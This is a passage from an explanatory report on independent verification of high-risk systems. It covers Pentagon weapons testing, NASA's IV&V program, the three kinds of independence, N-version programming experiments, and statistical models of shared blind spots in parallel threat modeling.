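The office then compares the drones with the missiles. For fiscal year 2025 it found these differences:

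- The GQM-163 needed to be able to fly the evasive paths and steep dives of some real missiles, and to fly farther.
- Both drones needed better jamming equipment, because without it the ship's combat system may not respond as it would in a real attack.
- The Navy needed a way to test against the hybrid missiles' change from subsonic to supersonic flight.
- The unmanned test ship was near the end of its service life, and the Navy would need a replacement.

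Simulation could fill only part of the gap. Recent programs for shipboard electronic warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy radar, had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for operational tests.

If a ship shot down every drone in its test, that would be good evidence that it can stop missiles that fly like the drones. It would be much weaker evidence about a missile that swerves, and almost no evidence about a hybrid, because the ship's crew and computers would never have faced a hybrid's sudden acceleration. The director gives separate opinions on the testing and on the weapon because a weapon can get a perfect score in an inadequate test, and Congress should be able to see both facts.

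To address some of these problems, the Navy was studying ways to improve the GQM-163's flight and adding a new jamming device to the BQM-177. The office described shortages that affected ship testing in general but did not score any particular ship, so its findings do not show how well a given ship would do against the harder missiles.

### Threat author, tester and developer

Most of the office's own work is at level two of the four levels of checking. It reads the services' plans (level one), then does its own analysis of the test data (level two). Because it can reject a plan, it also has some of the control it would have if it ran the tests.

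The Pentagon as a whole gets closer to level four, because the testers work from a threat model that the developer did not write. Intelligence staff describe the enemy, the test agency stages the attack, and the test office judges whether that attack resembles the enemy's and what the results mean. This keeps a developer from making its weapon look better by choosing a weak opponent, and keeps a test agency that has only slow targets from declaring that enemy missiles are slow.

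But the developer has no separate threat model to compare with the official one, so this is not parallel threat modeling. The Pentagon's request for bids bases the weapon's requirements on the official description of the threat. If intelligence staff underestimate an enemy missile, the engineers may design for the weaker missile and the testers may build a target that imitates it, in which case the ship would pass the test.

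The threat assessment also leaves out much of what a full threat model needs. It can establish that an enemy has a certain missile or can break into a certain kind of network, but someone still has to work out what that would do to a particular ship, including which radar the attack would disable and whether the crew could fight without it. Under the 2024 instruction, the working group that drafts the master plan also does this analysis. The group lists the functions that the mission depends on and identifies which threats could affect them. It includes the test agency, an intelligence representative and, for programs on the oversight list, someone from the Pentagon test office. But the program manager sets up the group and directs the analysis, so the people buying the weapon have the most influence over how it traces an enemy's attack to the harm it causes.

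Realistic testing makes up for some of this, because a field test can reveal a problem that nobody put in a plan. If sailors switch off a warning system because it sounds every few minutes, observers will see them do it, even if every threat assessment and risk analysis assumed the system would be on.

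## Three kinds of independence and the problem of shared mistakes

The NASA program works from the developer's documents, and the Pentagon test office works from tests that the armed services run, yet both have a reputation for independence. A checker can be independent in one respect and not in another. The committee that reviewed the Shuttle's software for the National Academies in 1993 called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of an outside check and judged it on three dimensions: technical, managerial and financial. NASA's software assurance standard uses the same three, as does IEEE 1012, the engineers' association's standard for verification and validation (IEEE, 2025).

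### What each kind requires

NASA defines technical independence to mean that the people analyzing a system took no part in developing it. They also have to work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system deals with it.

Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from both the developers and the program's managers. They decide which parts of the software to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work. They send their findings to both the developers and the managers, and don't need the developers' approval to do so.

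Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget. NASA explains that the checkers need not control the money themselves, as long as they have enough to finish the work and nobody uses funding to put pressure on them. NASA's *Tailoring IV&V project selections* is stricter and says the money should come from outside the project's budget.

Suppose the school governors ask a locksmith to check the alarm that a security company fitted. The locksmith is technically independent if he had no part in fitting it. If the company tells him to look only at the windows, he lacks managerial independence, and even a skilled locksmith will then miss the risk from a cleaner who has a key. He will miss the same risk if the company pays him by the hour and stops paying after he has checked the windows, because he lacks financial independence.

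### Independent of whom

The Pentagon test office belongs to the department whose weapons it judges, so whether it is independent depends on whom it needs to be independent of. It has strong managerial independence from the program manager and the manufacturer, since the manager buying a new missile can't edit the director's report to Congress. It has much less from the Secretary of Defense, who can't rewrite its reports but can cut its staff. Its technical independence is also partial, because its staff don't design weapons and do their own analysis, but the military services collect the data.

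The NASA program is independent of the projects it checks but not of NASA. In 2014 the agency's chief of safety chaired the program's board of advisers, which recommended which projects to fund. Each mission directorate had a representative on the board, so the divisions that run the missions had some say in which ones the program would check. That is probably unavoidable when an agency has to divide a limited budget. A project manager still cannot exempt his own mission, because NASA's chief of safety makes the final decision on any request to reduce or skip the analysis.

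The program's heavy reliance on contractors is only a limited problem, because none of NASA's three definitions of independence requires a checker to be a government employee. The 1988 committee objected to the Shuttle arrangement because IBM was checking its own software. A contractor whose firm did not work on the software, and who takes instructions from the program's managers, meets the definition of technical independence as well as a civil servant would.

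Contractors could still compromise the program's independence in less obvious ways. A firm that checks one NASA mission may hope to win development work on the next, and may not want to be known for awkward findings. Some contractor staff also worked close to the projects. In 2014, 22 of them were based at four NASA centres instead of in West Virginia. None of this proves that anyone softened a finding.

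NASA sometimes lets a developer choose and hire its own reviewer. The reviewer may be entirely separate from the engineers who wrote the software, so it can be technically independent, but its contract is with the developer, not NASA. NASA points out that this makes it harder for the agency to learn what the reviewer has found, how good the work is, and whether the reviewer and the developer still work well together. This matters because reviewers concentrate on the riskiest software, so their findings concern the risks that NASA has to decide whether to accept.

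When the developer hires the reviewer, NASA appoints a second team to watch the reviewer. This team attends the meetings between the reviewer and the developer, reads the reviewer's plan and asks for its reports. It usually does no technical analysis, so most of the problems it raises concern management. If it sees that the reviewer's analysis is systematically poor, it can examine the software itself, but it has to negotiate access with the developer. NASA can therefore recover some of the information it loses by letting the developer hire the reviewer, but not control of the reviewer's scope or pay.

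### The satellite that got only technical independence

NASA's tracking and data relay satellites provide communications for spacecraft in low Earth orbit. In 2009 NASA identified the software of one of them, TDRS-K, as a candidate for the program's analysis, but the program did not have enough money to do it. At the time, NASA did not require projects to record a missed analysis in their risk databases. Although no rule required it, the managers of TDRS-K decided to carry out extra verification and validation to increase their confidence in the software.

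The NASA Office of Inspector General judged that these extra checks were technically independent of the organisation that had developed the software, but not managerially or financially independent. After the satellite's launch in January 2013, its flight software let noise from a gyro, an instrument that senses which way a spacecraft is pointing, interfere with operations. As a result, the satellite had trouble reaching its proper orbit, and ground controllers had to send it a software fix.

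The auditors wrote that there was "no certainty" the program would have found the fault before launch. They established that the program had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk capability and could have analysed the software that controlled the gyro. Its analysts might well have examined that software, but to find the fault they would still have had to ask what a noisy gyro would do.

The auditors did not describe what the extra checks on TDRS-K covered, so the case does not prove that technical independence is not enough. The checkers may have missed the fault because the project's managers gave them too narrow a scope, because they had too little money, or because nobody thought of the noise. Full independence would have helped with the scope and the money, but not necessarily with the noise.

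The project did not record the fault in its risk database either, so other teams with similar gyro software could not easily learn from it. Money was still short in fiscal year 2014, when NASA identified 17 projects for the program's analysis and funded it for 13. The four it left out included TDRS-L, the next satellite in the series. The auditors recommended that NASA record the risk whenever a project goes without the analysis, and NASA agreed.

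### Twenty-seven versions of one program

All three kinds of independence concern the relationship between the checker and the developer. People often assume that two teams who work apart will also make different mistakes. Software engineers relied on this assumption in N-version programming, where several teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. If three versions each fail once in a thousand cases, and fail independently, any particular two will fail together only once in a million.

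N-version programming dates from 1978, and its cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Now that language models have made programs cheap to write, people have begun experimenting with it again.

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted the assumption because people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work alone. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports their large test of it. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions, such as whether some set of the echoes fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether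 to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a separate program that they had good reason to trust. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

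But the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Given each program's failure rate, independent failures would have produced about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed. There were 1,255, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

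Roughly half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This works in pure mathematics, but the cosine barely changes for angles near zero, so a computer's rounding can make two slightly different angles appear equal. Other students, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle at one of the points could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. This second mistake closely resembles a gap in a threat model, because the students reasoned correctly about the cases they listed but left one out.

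The two universities were on opposite sides of the country, but the common faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both. Experience did not reliably prevent shared mistakes either, since the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with other students. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

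### The replies to the experiment

The result annoyed advocates of N-version programming, particularly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted these critics at length and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. The critics argued that students had written small programs by a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study, in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

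Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test. In their own experiment, programs often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. A voting system's reliability depends on whether failures coincide, and they found no sign that the UCLA study had measured this. They also noted that the UCLA teams worked from a 64-page specification that dictated many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

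Knight and Leveson's strongest evidence came from a different experiment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* gives the results of this study of 20 programs from four universities. Dave Eckhardt of NASA's Langley Research Center led the team, which included John Kelly, one of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the students used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and their programs did not fail independently either.

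Some of the criticism is still valid. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result held only for the program they had used, and that real systems can be thousands of times longer. Extra versions also helped on average in their experiment. The average failure rate fell from about 0.0007 for a single program to about 0.00004 for a system of three programs that took a majority vote, though independent failures would have brought it down to about 0.000001. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

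### Why separate teams miss the same things

Leaving a harm pathway (a route by which a system could cause harm) out of a threat model is like a program failing on an input. In a majority vote, two wrong programs beat a correct one, but when two threat models are compared, a pathway that only one team thought of stays on the combined list until somebody rules it out. So the question is how often both teams miss the same pathway.

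*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives a mathematical model of shared mistakes in programs. It defines θ(x) as the chance that a randomly chosen team would get input x wrong. For threat models, θ(x) would be the chance that a randomly chosen team misses pathway x, and it is high for pathways that most people find hard to see.

Suppose that two teams never communicate. For any one pathway, their errors are then independent, and the chance that both miss it is θ(x) × θ(x). To find the chance that both miss a pathway picked at random, take the average of θ² over all the pathways. By a standard identity in statistics, that average has two parts:

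average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the answer if we assume independence. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between pathways, and it can't be negative. So two teams will miss the same pathway more often than independence predicts unless every pathway is equally hard to see, which is very unlikely.

Suppose there are ten harm pathways. Each team has a 0.05 chance of missing each of the first nine and a 0.8 chance of missing the tenth.

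1. On average, a team misses a pathway with probability (9 × 0.05 + 0.8) / 10 = 0.125.
2. If misses were independent across the whole list, both teams would miss a pathway with probability 0.125² = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent.
3. In fact the probability is (9 × 0.05² + 0.8²) / 10 = 0.066, or 6.6 per cent.

Nearly all of the 6.6 per cent comes from the tenth pathway. When one team misses a pathway, it is usually that one, so the chance that the other team has missed the same pathway rises from 12.5 per cent to 53 per cent. Adding more teams of the same kind helps little. Three teams would all miss a pathway 5.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent if their misses were independent.

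The calculation assumes that the teams work in complete isolation, so its result is the best that separation alone can achieve. Two teams that read each other's drafts could do worse, because one team's omission might make the other less likely to think of the pathway. Parallel threat modeling prevents such copying, but it can't prevent blind spots that come from the difficulty of the problem, from shared training and reading, or from a shared method, such as the Shuttle failure analysis that had no place for software.

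Measuring θ would require many teams to tackle the same problem, which nobody funds outside an experiment. The model also describes an average over all the teams that might have done the work, so it can't be used to tell how much two particular teams have in common. It does show that working separately is not evidence that teams make different mistakes. Finding out how much a government AI institute's blind spots overlap with a developer's requires comparing their work.

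### Choosing a different method on purpose

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own θ, because a pathway that is hard to see with one method may be easy to see with another. The chance that both teams miss a random pathway becomes the product of their average θs plus the covariance of the two θs. This covariance measures whether the same pathways are hard for both and, unlike a variance, can be negative.

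Suppose that one team traces attacks forward, starting from what an attacker can get hold of, and the other works backward from the worst outcomes. Each method has one pathway that it usually misses, but not the same one:

| Pathways | Chance that the forward team misses it | Chance that the backward team misses it | Chance that both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary pathways | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
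| One that is hard to see going forward | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| One that is hard to see going backward | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Average over all ten | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.01 |

Each team still misses 12.5 per cent of pathways on average, but both teams now miss the same pathway only 1 per cent of the time. That figure would be 1.6 per cent if their misses were independent, and 6.6 per cent if they used the same method.

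Littlewood and colleagues were cautious about this result. They thought nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project at the time, and they suspected that the difficulties of two methods usually overlap. Even so, using two methods that are equally good on average should be better than using one of them twice. A much weaker method may not be worth adding, however different it is, because it will miss too many of the pathways that the better method also misses.

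The case for using different methods may be stronger for checking a system than for building one. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to two checks on a single program, where θ becomes the chance that a check misses a particular fault. Repeating a check brings diminishing returns, because a fault that survived it once is probably one the check is bad at finding. A different kind of check has less of this problem. Littlewood and colleagues thought real benefits were more plausible from combining different checks than from writing several versions of a program, partly because the differences between checks seemed easier to measure. They illustrated the approach with data from a railway signalling application.

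Separation can also make mistakes harder to catch. Airbus used separately written versions of the flight software in several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against this for its 777. Boeing reasoned that it would have had to restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. The NASA program faces the same tradeoff when its analysts attend the developer's meetings, where they learn how the system works but may also pick up the developer's assumptions.

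A team can get some of both benefits by writing its own account first and talking to the developer afterwards, as the outside contractors at Marshall Space Flight Center did. The order matters because the team can't forget the developer's list once it has read it.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Suppose a checker's threat model lists 20 harm pathways, the developer's lists 15, and 10 appear in both. The most useful result is the list of differences, which gives the developer 10 pathways to consider that it had left out and gives the checker 5. Together the two lists contain 25 different pathways.

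The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many pathways neither team has found. Biologists devised this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) examined using the method to estimate how many defects two inspectors have missed in a software document, and so decide whether to inspect it again.

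Here the developer found 10 of the checker's 20 pathways, or half. If it also found half of all the pathways that exist, its total of 15 implies that there are 30. Biologists call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* gives the formula for defects, which multiplies the two teams' totals and divides by the number that both found: 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

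With lists this short, a few more or fewer matches change the estimate a lot. If only 8 pathways had matched, the estimate would be about 37 or 38 in total, with about 10 unseen. If 12 had matched, it would be 25, with 2 unseen. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a match, since two teams may describe the same pathway in different words, or one may split into three steps what the other treats as one. That decision can easily change the total by as much.

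Shared blind spots are a more serious problem because they bias the estimate downward. The formula assumes that the developer is as likely to find a pathway that the checker missed as one that the checker found. This is false if some pathways are hard for everybody. Both teams find the easy ones, so the overlap is large, which suggests that little is left to find.

The formula can badly underestimate how many pathways are missing, as the earlier example shows when scaled up to 100 pathways. Each team has a 0.05 chance of missing any one of 90 pathways and a 0.8 chance of missing any one of the other 10. On average, each team lists about 88, and about 82 appear on both lists. The combined list then has about 93 pathways and the formula estimates a total of about 94, so the teams would conclude that at most one was missing. They have actually missed between six and seven, nearly all from the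 10 that are hard to find.

The error is larger if neither team can find some of the pathways. Suppose the true total in the case of 20 and 15 is 42, because 12 pathways depend on a fact that neither team knows. The lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 30. The formula can also overestimate the total if the teams use such different methods that their lists overlap very little.

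Studies of software inspections suggest that the estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method with real inspection data. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough, and they substantially underestimated the number of defects. A comparison between one government institute and one developer has only two lists. A high estimate of missing pathways gives the teams a good reason to keep looking, but an estimate close to zero may only mean that both teams find the same pathways easy to spot.

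## What NASA's program has caught and missed

Capture–recapture estimates how many faults two teams have both missed. But whether a second team is worth paying for depends on how many faults it finds that the developer would not have found in time. Nobody can count these directly, because once the checkers report a fault, the developer fixes it without learning whether its own tests would have caught it later. The best evidence comes from comparing projects that had separate checkers with projects that did not.

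### Projects with and without separate checkers

In the late 1990s NASA's Langley Research Center paid for an experiment at Virginia Tech in which two groups of developers wrote software to the same requirements, but only one group had independent checkers. According to *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), the technical report on the experiment, that group found errors earlier, removed them in much less time and produced a more robust system. Arthur, Gröner and colleagues published the results in *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (1999). Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, report that the group with independent checkers found errors a full phase of development earlier and removed them with half the effort. They add that both groups had people verifying the software, so the experiment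 compared outside checkers with in-house ones.

The comparison had only one group on each side, so the group with outside checkers may simply have had better programmers. Statistical tests on the individual faults can show that the two groups differed, but not why.

The Software Engineering Laboratory, a research group at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, had reached a much less favourable result in about 1981. Page, in *Methodology Evaluation*, describes its trial on two real projects, both of which wrote ground software for satellite operations. A separate team verified the requirements and design, ran its own system tests and fixed nothing itself. It cost 16 to 18 per cent as much effort as the development. The laboratory compared the two projects with two similar ones that had gone into operation about two years earlier, and set a target for each of seven measures:

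| Measure | Target | Result with a checking team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded errors that came from the requirements | Fall by half | Fell by 84 to 90 per cent |
| Share of design errors that involved several components | Fall by half | Rose slightly |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | Fall by half | Fell by less than 30 per cent |
| Relative cost of correcting those late errors | Fall by 20 to 25 per cent | No change |
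| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Below the usual 29 per cent | 26.6 and 31.1 per cent |
| Errors in operation per thousand lines of code | Below the usual 0.5 to 0.6 | Above it on both projects |
| Developers' staff-months per thousand lines | No more than the usual 1.7 | 2.2 |

Including the checkers' work, the two projects cost about 85 per cent more than the earlier pair. Page concluded that the checking team was very expensive, did not improve the process, and was "a management headache". He also expected a second and third attempt to go better, because his staff made many mistakes the first time they used the method.

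The trial is weak evidence about full independence because the checkers worked for the same contractor as the developers, in a different part of the company, much as IBM's second group did on the Shuttle. Page also blamed some of the developers' lost productivity on "other problems". On the other hand, the comparison of errors in operation may have made the checked projects look better than they were. They had been in maintenance for only five or six months when the laboratory counted the errors, compared with 14 and 25 months for the earlier two projects.

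*Software Verification and Validation* (Wallace and Fujii, 1989), a report for the government's standards institute, compares the Goddard trial with Radatz's 1981 study of four military projects. The military projects had between 90,000 and 176,000 lines of code, and the largest Goddard project was just over half the size of the smallest military one. The military checkers reported 1,259 discrepancies and found between 50 and 89 per cent of the errors before development testing began. On the two projects where they started with the requirements, Radatz estimated that early detection saved between 92 and 180 per cent of what the checking cost. Where they started later, it saved 20 to 28 per cent.

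Radatz's savings include the hours that programmers would otherwise have spent finding each error, which assumes that they would have looked for it and found it. The Goddard figures are less favorable to checking but come from recorded hours, so they deserve more weight on cost. They don't count heavily against the NASA program, because it concentrates on large missions and flight software. The Goddard projects typically took about eight staff-years, and Page himself expected a checking team to pay for itself on ground projects of 10 to 12 staff-years and on flight software of only five or six.

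### Returns of 83 to 1

NASA's attempts to show that the checks save money have the same difficulty. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined the outside checks on the software that updated the Shuttle's flight data on launch day. Intermetrics, the contractor that had also checked the Shuttle's flight software, had filed 109 reports. It withdrew two because the problems weren't real, and the researchers excluded seven more that were unrelated to software development. The remaining 100 reports contained 695 errors.

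Five of the nine software components had the usual requirements and design documents. Of the errors Intermetrics found in those five, it found 88 per cent before the developer started coding. The other four lacked some or all of the documents, and there the figure was only 25 per cent. This is good evidence that outside checkers find errors earlier when the developer gives them these documents.

The study by Neal and colleagues is poor evidence on whether the checks saved money. The researchers, one of whom worked for Intermetrics, had no data on how serious the errors were or what they cost to fix, and they did not count errors the developer found itself. They still accepted the hypothesis that the checks had reduced the cost of the software, using savings figures from older studies.

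In 2006 the NASA program announced a much larger figure. It reported a return of 83 to 1 on its spending, worth $1.6 billion in that year alone. *Rocket science and big money*, an essay posted on a discussion forum, reconstructs the calculation:

1. The program counted 2,239 serious issues that its analysts had found over several years, and sorted them by the stage of development at which they had found them.
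2. It weighted each issue by how much more the fault would have cost to fix in operation. For an issue found in the requirements, the weight was 200.
3. There were 794 of those, which contributed 158,800 points to a total of 186,505.
4. It divided the total by the number of issues, which gave 83, and multiplied this by the $19 million it had spent on staff that year.

The result is the average weight of an issue and doesn't measure savings. Converting it to dollars would require knowing what a typical fault costs to fix, which the calculation leaves out. The calculation also assumes that without the program, every fault would have lasted until the mission was flying. If the developer had caught each one at the next stage, the ratio would have been less than 3 to 1. Assuming this may overestimate developers, but the program offered no evidence for its own assumption.

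At Goddard, Page found that an error discovered after acceptance testing began cost between four and five times as much to correct as one found earlier. That gives some support to the idea that late fixes cost far more, but it doesn't justify applying a multiplier of 200 to every issue.

A 2008 NASA study estimated returns on investment of between 1.5 and 12, but its team couldn't find an agreed method for calculating them. Hunt (2012), a consultant who thinks the checks are worth their cost, described the study in a talk, *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*. He noted that most such studies assume that every fault would have reached operation.

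In Hunt's formula, whether outside checking pays for itself depends on the quality of the developer's work. He assumes that checking costs 30 per cent as much as writing the software, and that fixing a fault discovered in operation costs as much as writing 100 lines of code. For every 1,000 lines, the checkers cost as much as writing 300 lines, so to break even they must catch three faults that would otherwise have reached operation. Arthur and Nance cite a lower cost for checking, 10 to 18 per cent, which would lower the break-even point to between one and two faults.

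Goddard's ground software averaged 0.5 to 0.6 errors per thousand lines in operation, so few that even checkers who caught every one would not have earned back their cost by this formula. Checking becomes a worse investment as developers become more careful, and the Shuttle's managers reasoned roughly this way in 1991. The argument for checking a crewed spacecraft therefore has to rest on the harm a single fault could do. Hunt also thought that safety mattered more than cost.

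### What a count of issues can show

NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* gives the program's results for fiscal year 2022, which seem to be the latest published totals. The program "identified, mitigated and closed" 26 high-priority risks that affected 15 projects. Twenty-one of the risks related directly to software assurance. The program's work that year included the first Artemis flight, the James Webb Space Telescope and the second test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule.

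Nobody can tell from these numbers how many failures the program prevented. A recorded risk may be only a suspicion, and the program could close it because the developer changed the software or because further work showed the suspicion was unfounded. A real defect may never cause harm if the conditions that trigger it never arise, and the developer might have found it anyway. One defect can also produce several issues, and a single fix closes them all.

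A low count of issues is no more informative than a high one. The team that checked the Curiosity rover's wake-up sequence found only minor issues, perhaps because there was little to find or because it missed something. The rover later woke up safely, which fits the first explanation better. Counts also leave out some of the benefit. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) identifies the constant feedback between checkers and developers as the greatest value of the checks.

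The program could get a better measure by sealing its findings on one component until the developer finishes testing, then checking which faults remain. The developer would have to correct those faults late and at greater expense, and few managers of a crewed mission would agree to leave a known fault in place even for a few months. Managers might accept this on a cheap uncrewed mission, but the information would be less useful there.

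### The projects that nobody put forward

The program can't find faults in software it doesn't examine, and in 2003 NASA's Inspector General reported that the agency had not ensured that all the relevant projects were assessed for independent analysis. According to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003), which reproduces the audit's summary, NASA had never given the staff in Fairmont a complete list of its software projects, so they had tried to make one by phoning NASA centres and searching the agency's websites.

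One project the program had not reached was a $72 million laboratory for fluid and combustion experiments aboard the International Space Station. After the auditors raised it, the program told the project's manager to carry out the assessment, and he and his colleagues concluded that the software needed independent analysis. The auditors recommended that NASA regularly send the program a full and accurate list of projects, and that the agency's chief engineer check that the program followed up on it. NASA agreed with the intent but chose other means, which the auditors accepted provided that two parts of the agency coordinated well.

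The audit also found a gap in NASA's contract with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages many of NASA's robotic missions. The California Institute of Technology runs JPL for NASA.

The contract did not require JPL to follow NASA's policy on independent analysis, and JPL's own rules did not require its project managers to do the assessment. NASA's managers told the auditors that amending the contract would not be prudent or cost-effective, so they put the requirement into the next one, which took effect in October 2003.

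### The two Mars spacecraft

JPL managed both spacecraft that NASA lost at Mars in late 1999. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet because a ground program reported the force of the orbiter's thruster firings in imperial units, while the navigators' software expected metric ones. NASA's investigation board listed poor verification and validation of ground software among the contributing causes, and it could not tell whether anyone had checked that software independently. While the Polar Lander was still on its way, the board recommended that its team verify units throughout the mission. The lander was lost three weeks later, probably in a crash caused by the false signal from its legs, which had nothing to do with units.

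The contract did not require JPL to have either spacecraft's software analysed in Fairmont, so the losses are better evidence of a gap in coverage than of a fault the analysts overlooked, although the program may have examined the software anyway.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew. It was supposed to set its clock by the rocket's during the countdown, but it did so too early and ended up 11 hours off, according to SpaceNews' *Starliner in orbit*. As a result, the capsule did not fire its engines on time after separating from the rocket. Mission managers cancelled the docking with the International Space Station and brought the capsule home after two days.

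During those two days, engineers searched the software for other errors that could endanger the flight. They found that it had the wrong map of the thruster valves on the service module, the section that the capsule sheds before re-entry. The error was evidently not hard to find once they had a reason to look for it. The module could have struck the capsule after they separated, but Boeing corrected the error in time. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a member of NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that reports to NASA and Congress, who saw "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

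A joint NASA and Boeing review team then examined the two software errors and an interruption in communications. It reported 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing and 61 corrective actions, according to GeekWire. By July 2020 NASA put the total at 80 recommendations. The team wanted Boeing to strengthen its code reviews and run end-to-end tests on equipment closer to the real spacecraft. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA Safety Panel Raises Software Safety Concerns of Boeing's Starliner Capsule* (2020) reported that the safety panel was more concerned with the rigour of Boeing's verification as a whole than with the particular errors.

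NASA also reviewed its own part in the flight. Among other changes, it promised to station staff with Boeing's software team, audit more of the flight software and improve the "performance" of its independent verification and validation. It did not disclose whether the analysts in Fairmont had examined the clock or the valve software before the flight. The promise to improve their performance suggests that NASA had some independent analysis under way and thought it inadequate. The analysts could have read the faulty code and missed the errors, or spent their time on other capabilities they had ranked higher. These failures, one of analysis and one of scope, would need different remedies.

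### When a project says no

A project can skip the program's analysis if it gets a waiver, or it can receive a finding and decide not to act on it.

In each report on the Shuttle's launch-day software, the checkers recommended a correction and described what might happen without it. The organisation responsible for the software had to answer formally. NASA, the checkers, the developer and the quality assurance staff then reviewed the answers in a working group. A report that affected safety stayed open until somebody had made an adequate correction, so the developer could not close it by disagreeing. For other findings, the project's managers can accept the risk, and the program can take the matter to a higher level of NASA.

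NASA's guidance requires a manager who accepts a risk to record the decision in the project's risk database, along with the assumptions and conditions behind it. Suppose the manager of the fictional Mars lander accepts the risk the analyst found because the legs' jolt lasts only five milliseconds and the software ignores any signal shorter than ten. If a later test shows a jolt of thirty milliseconds, an engineer who opens the database can see that the reason for accepting the risk no longer holds, even if she hadn't known about the original argument.

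For years NASA had no equivalent rule for projects that went without the analysis. In January 2013 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel recommended that NASA decide how critical software must be to require independent analysis, and create a formal waiver for any such software that did not get it. The panel wanted NASA to record why it accepted the risk, as it would for any other known risk. NASA issued new guidance that December. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General judged that the guidance met the recommendation only in part, because it did not explicitly require that record. NASA promised to add the requirement by June 2015, which was too late to affect TDRS-K.

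## What the Pentagon test office has changed, and when it was overruled

The Pentagon's test office reports faults in weapons but can't order a repair or cancel a purchase. After the Pentagon cut the office's staff in 2025, officials told CNN that it had no enforcement mechanism and could not legally shut anything down. Pentagon officials can go ahead with a weapon that has tested badly, but Congress will have the office's report on it. By contrast, a NASA manager who accepts a risk records the decision in the project's own database.

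### How far the office can hold up a purchase

Full-rate production can't begin until the director submits a report, which gives the director some control over timing. In 2013 the Navy was approaching full-rate production of the P-8A Poseidon, a submarine-hunting patrol aircraft. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), the Navy had postponed wide-area submarine search, one of its main reasons for buying the aircraft, to a second version. The office rejected the Navy's test plans for that version and said it would not submit its report on the first version until the two sides agreed on tests for the second. The Navy agreed to a more expensive plan, and production went ahead on schedule.

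The office has less leverage over low-rate production, which doesn't require the director's report. It refused to approve the master test plan for a Marine Corps air defence radar because it thought the plan for improving the radar's reliability was unrealistic. The program received permission for low-rate production in March 2014 anyway. Soon afterwards the Navy commissioned a panel to review the radar's reliability, and the panel found much the same problems.

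The office rarely refuses a plan outright. In fiscal years 2010 to 2014 it approved 245 master plans and 375 operational test plans and turned down 14 documents, some of which it approved after changes. Most of the arguing happens while the services are still drafting the plans.

### What GAO found in the case histories

The office had a poor start. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six weapons and concluded that the office had some effect on how the services tested but minimal effect on major production decisions. According to the National Academies, auditors also found that the office had copied text verbatim from the services' documents. The office agreed and blamed a shortage of staff. It had put its early effort into test planning, which improved.

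GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) was more favourable. Its auditors studied 13 weapons, interviewed more than three dozen of the officials and analysts involved, and recorded what the office had changed:

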